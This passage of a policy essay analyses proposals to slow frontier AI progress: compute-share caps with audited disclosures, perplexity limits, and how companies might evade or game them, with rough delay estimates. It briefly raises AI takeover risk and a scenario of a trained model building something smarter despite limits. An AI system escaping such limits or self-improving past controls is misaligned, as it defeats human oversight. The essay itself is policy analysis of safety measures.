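2. The company converts its different chips into one unit, such as the H100-equivalent. Using both AI and human reviewers, it then sorts the jobs into those that advance AI capabilities and those that don't. It also estimates how much of its compute was idle.
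3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, its estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it classified as not advancing capabilities.
4. An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

So far this is only a reporting duty, since the company may still use its compute as it likes. The hardest part is sorting capabilities research from other work. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also makes models safer, and they admit that they can't define the category precisely. A broad definition leaves less room for a company to disguise its research, but it also restricts a good deal of useful safety work.

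The disclosures also need a penalty for lying. Dean and Larsen would first have companies include them in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, where a false statement carries a penalty of at most $1 million. They want to move the disclosures as soon as possible to financial filings or a regulation with heavier liability. They think chief executives would then check their own staff more carefully to avoid signing something false.

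### Moving compute out of research

Once outsiders can trust the figures, a company can show that it is pacing by moving compute from capabilities research to other uses. Dean and Larsen illustrate this with an imaginary company:

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
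| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that does not advance capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The share that advances capabilities (the first two rows) falls from 66 percent to 20. The company keeps all its chips and has well over twice as much compute for its customers, so it could earn more from its current models, though it would have to wait longer for better ones.

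Larsen and Dean (2026), who posted the same proposal on the project's blog, roughly estimated that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. By this they mean that AI research would accelerate rapidly once AI does most of it. The estimate assumes the cap starts on time, which would require companies or governments to act within weeks. Any such figure also depends on when the acceleration would otherwise have begun, how much research slows when it loses compute, and whether every company that could start the acceleration first obeys the cap. Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

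The formula used earlier for the chip controls gives a rough check. Cutting the share from 66 percent to 15 reduces a company's research compute by a factor of 66/15 = 4.4, so the delay is

ln(4.4) / ln(5) ≈ 0.92 years

or about 11 months. The close agreement may be partly luck. The formula assumes that research compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year, as the compute for frontier training runs has done. If it grew more slowly, the same cut would set a company back further.

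Larsen and Dean say that a one-year delay is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the time to adopt something more durable, such as Plan A or a MIRI agreement called Plan S. The cap's value therefore depends heavily on what governments do with the year. If they did nothing, companies would face the same danger a year later, although safety researchers would have had longer to work.

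### What a 6 percent error would cost

Dean and Larsen concede that their four basic steps would not be reliable enough to verify a real slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, "even under significant adversarial pressure". That figure is a forecast for a system they designed, not a result from trial audits, but it is an unusually explicit estimate of how much evasion a limit might have to tolerate.

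Their summary of the claim leaves unclear what the 6 percent is a percentage of. If it means six percentage points of the company's total compute, a company that reported 15 percent might really be using 21 percent. If it means 6 percent of the reported figure, the true share would be at most 15.9 percent (15 × 1.06). The first reading fits the disclosures better, because they divide up total compute and a company could hide research in any part of it. It is also the more cautious reading for anyone deciding whether the cap is worth having.

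The same formula shows how much delay would remain at different levels of evasion:

| True share that advances capabilities | Error | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | None | 11.0 months |
| 15.9% | 6% of the reported figure | 10.6 months |
| 21% | 6 percentage points | 8.5 months |
| 31.5% | 16.5 percentage points | 5.5 months |
| 66% | 51 percentage points | None |

Evasion shortens the delay by about two and a half months on the more cautious reading and by about two weeks on the other. The delay disappears only if the company secretly does as much research as it would have done without the cap, which would mean using more than four times the share it reports.

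Evasion does more damage if research speeds up in direct proportion to its compute. Suppose the cap stretches three and a half months of work to fifteen and a half, the one-year delay that Larsen and Dean expect. At 21 percent, the same work would take about eleven months, reducing the delay to seven and a half. The cap would still produce well over half of the expected delay.

These figures may mislead because they are, in a sense, averages, while the date of an intelligence explosion depends on the fastest company. If one leading developer hides six percentage points of research, the delay could shrink to eight and a half months even though every other company obeys. The cheat would also have 40 percent more research compute than an honest rival of the same size. Once companies know that auditors can't distinguish 15 percent from 21 percent, a dishonest one may treat 21 percent as the real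 limit.

A government could recover the lost months by lowering the cap to 9 percent, so that a company hiding six points would reach only 15 percent. But honest companies would then lose two-fifths of their permitted research to make up for cheating by others, which is a more serious version of the complaint about fishing quotas.

The random sample of projects would make some kinds of cheating risky. In Dean and Larsen's example, research that does not advance capabilities uses 11 percent of the paced company's compute. Suppose the company has mislabeled one of those 11 points. If it draws 30 projects at random in proportion to their compute, the chance that the sample misses all the mislabeled ones is

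(10/11)^30 ≈ 0.06

So there is about a 94 percent chance that the company would have to describe at least one of them in public. Somebody would still have to recognize it from the description, and the company might describe it dishonestly. The sample also excludes any compute missing from the log, so auditors also need an inventory of the chips.

### A limit on prediction error

Pacing could also limit how good a model gets, instead of how much research a company does. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests that all developers set common limits using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It also includes OpenAI's own perplexity figures.

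A model gives every possible next token a probability. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, its average error, or loss, is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and its perplexity is e^L. Better models have lower scores. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

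Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity (another name for the loss) reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. Current methods of checking a model's behavior will probably also work less well by then. Under the proposal, companies would therefore agree not to go beyond a certain score until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. They would then set the next limit.

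A compute threshold goes out of date as developers learn to do more with the same compute. Perplexity has an advantage because a more efficient training method improves a model's perplexity even if the developer uses no more chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, who considers perplexity a much better guide than compute for this reason.

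Loss per token can't be compared directly between companies that divide text into tokens differently. The blogger Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two equally good models have a total loss of 1,000 on the same passage. If one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, so the second looks closer to the limit although it predicts the passage no better. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is easy. It is, since the total loss can be divided by the number of characters, for example, but the companies would have to agree on the adjustment.

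A bigger problem is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach it to write code or solve scientific problems. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures in reply to Pachocki, but noted that the figures don't depend on this later stage.

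In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight models with the same perplexity, meaning they were equally good at prediction. Their scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress, stretching a year's worth to about 23 months.

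None of that progress would involve evasion, because the limit would permit it. A year of full compliance with the perplexity limit would delay AI by a little under six months, whereas a 15 percent cap on research might delay it by eight and a half months even if companies hid six percentage points. The comparison is rough, but it shows that a limit's scope can matter more than how many people break it.

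### The critique of December 2

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), of the AI Futures Project, also warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could game the measure by making a model's score worse without making the model much less useful. Crude attempts would be obvious, but to catch subtler ones, auditors would have to read the company's training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. It might sometimes be unclear what counts as gaming, since a company could change its training method for good technical reasons and get a worse score as a side effect.

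They also repeat Lifland's objection to merely delaying training runs. If a company later broke the limit, or the industry relaxed it, the algorithms companies discovered in the meantime could quickly bring AI almost back to its old course. They acknowledge that their own proposal has a similar weakness, because a company could quickly move its compute back into research. They also think today's base models may already be good enough that further training could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build something smarter despite the limit.

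Larsen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the limit would do good if a reasonable third party judged compliance. A later burst of progress would make the limit worse than no limit only if it outweighed the time gained earlier. They expect people to notice the most blatant gaming and improve the rules in response. They compare an imperfect limit with no limit, and would keep the limit even though some companies might get around it. But they assess only its effects and make no claim about a government's right to impose it. In Pachocki's description, companies would commit to the limits themselves, so no government need be involved.

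### Lost benefits and foreign rivals

Slower progress would delay any benefits from more capable models. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, mentions faster economic growth and new cures for diseases. It would therefore make pacing conditional. Officials would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research were likely to be dangerous, and companies would have a reason to move resources elsewhere only if they crossed a threshold. This avoids giving up benefits unnecessarily, but it depends on someone noticing the danger in time.

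Where the compute for safety research comes from affects who loses. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modeled a company that can expand safety research by taking compute from customers or from capabilities research. If the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed, taking compute from customers, mostly early on, reduces it to 51 percent. If it starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research did less than one percentage point better. A developer could argue from this that a government can get most of the safety benefit without slowing capabilities research. But the result depends on the values Gan chose for the model, and a 51 percent chance of catastrophe would still be a strong reason to look for something better.

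Lifland and colleagues respond to the concern that rivals would not slow down by arguing that Chinese companies would also slow somewhat, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, not a few months' lead in research. Parrack expects compute to increasingly substitute for researchers as AI does more of the research, so the United States could slow down and still catch up quickly if it had to. That argument depends on the chip controls continuing to work.

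PauseAI campaigns for an immediate pause, but its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* concedes that an international pause without proper enforcement might be worse than none, because it could let a less cautious developer get ahead. This concern, too, is about what a pause would achieve, not whether governments may impose one.

### Power for auditors

Auditors would need extensive access to a company's internal systems and might see unreleased models, research plans and the work of individual employees. Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, the company's log would also include transcripts of customers' conversations, except where the company had agreed not to keep them. An auditor could leak secrets, favor one company over another or become too friendly with the staff. Reducing the error much below six points would presumably require even closer inspection. A government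 that insisted on catching everything would therefore have to justify a greater intrusion to gain at most about two and a half more months.

Auditors could also have too little power. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that METR's work at Anthropic, the one example of an outside evaluator with employee-level access, was voluntary. A company could cooperate while the findings did it no harm and withdraw once an audit threatened its research. Another reader noted that bank examiners don't have this problem, because the law gives them access that a bank can't really refuse.

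People dispute whether American law already allows any of this. Lifland and colleagues think the government could require companies to pace AI today with little preparation. A reader objected that no existing statute mentions compute allocation or frontier training runs, and that passing one would take years. Others replied that Congress can pass emergency laws in days and that the government had already controlled models without a specific statute. That last point shows only that officials have the power to impose such controls. If they imposed a research cap by private letter, companies could make the same complaints about secrecy and doubtful authority that followed the June order against Anthropic, even if the audits were accurate. A statute could avoid much of this by defining the categories of research in advance, limiting what auditors may keep or share, and letting companies appeal.

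### Public support for slowing down

Most Americans seem to want slower development. In the October AP-NORC poll that josefely quotes, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, and 27 percent thought the speed was about right. Most members of each party, most men and women, and most people in every age group thought it was too fast.

What they would support is less clear. josefely lists many reasons for wanting a slowdown, including lost jobs, inequality, cyberattacks and data centers' electricity use. People with different worries may want different rules. Someone who objects to data centers, for example, would gain nothing from a plan that keeps every chip running and gives more of them to customers. People can also say AI is moving too fast without supporting a 15 percent cap or auditors who can read company records.

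Public support for a particular cap gives elected legislators a reason to act, and makes it harder to say that a small group of worried experts forced the limit on everyone else. But even a clear majority would not establish that the government had a moral right to impose the cap. A majority can support a rule that treats a few people unfairly, and unpopular companies are still owed fair treatment. Nor would the cap become unjustified if the public lost interest while the danger stayed the same.

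The people who would have to obey a cap are mostly employees of a few AI companies. Tyler's research suggests that they would be more likely to comply if they thought the authorities were entitled to make the rule. The letter is better evidence of their views than a national poll, although its signatories were self-selected and asked only for preparation. If many of them would willingly follow a fair rule, a company would find it harder to hide forbidden research from its own staff, and auditors would have fewer violations to find.
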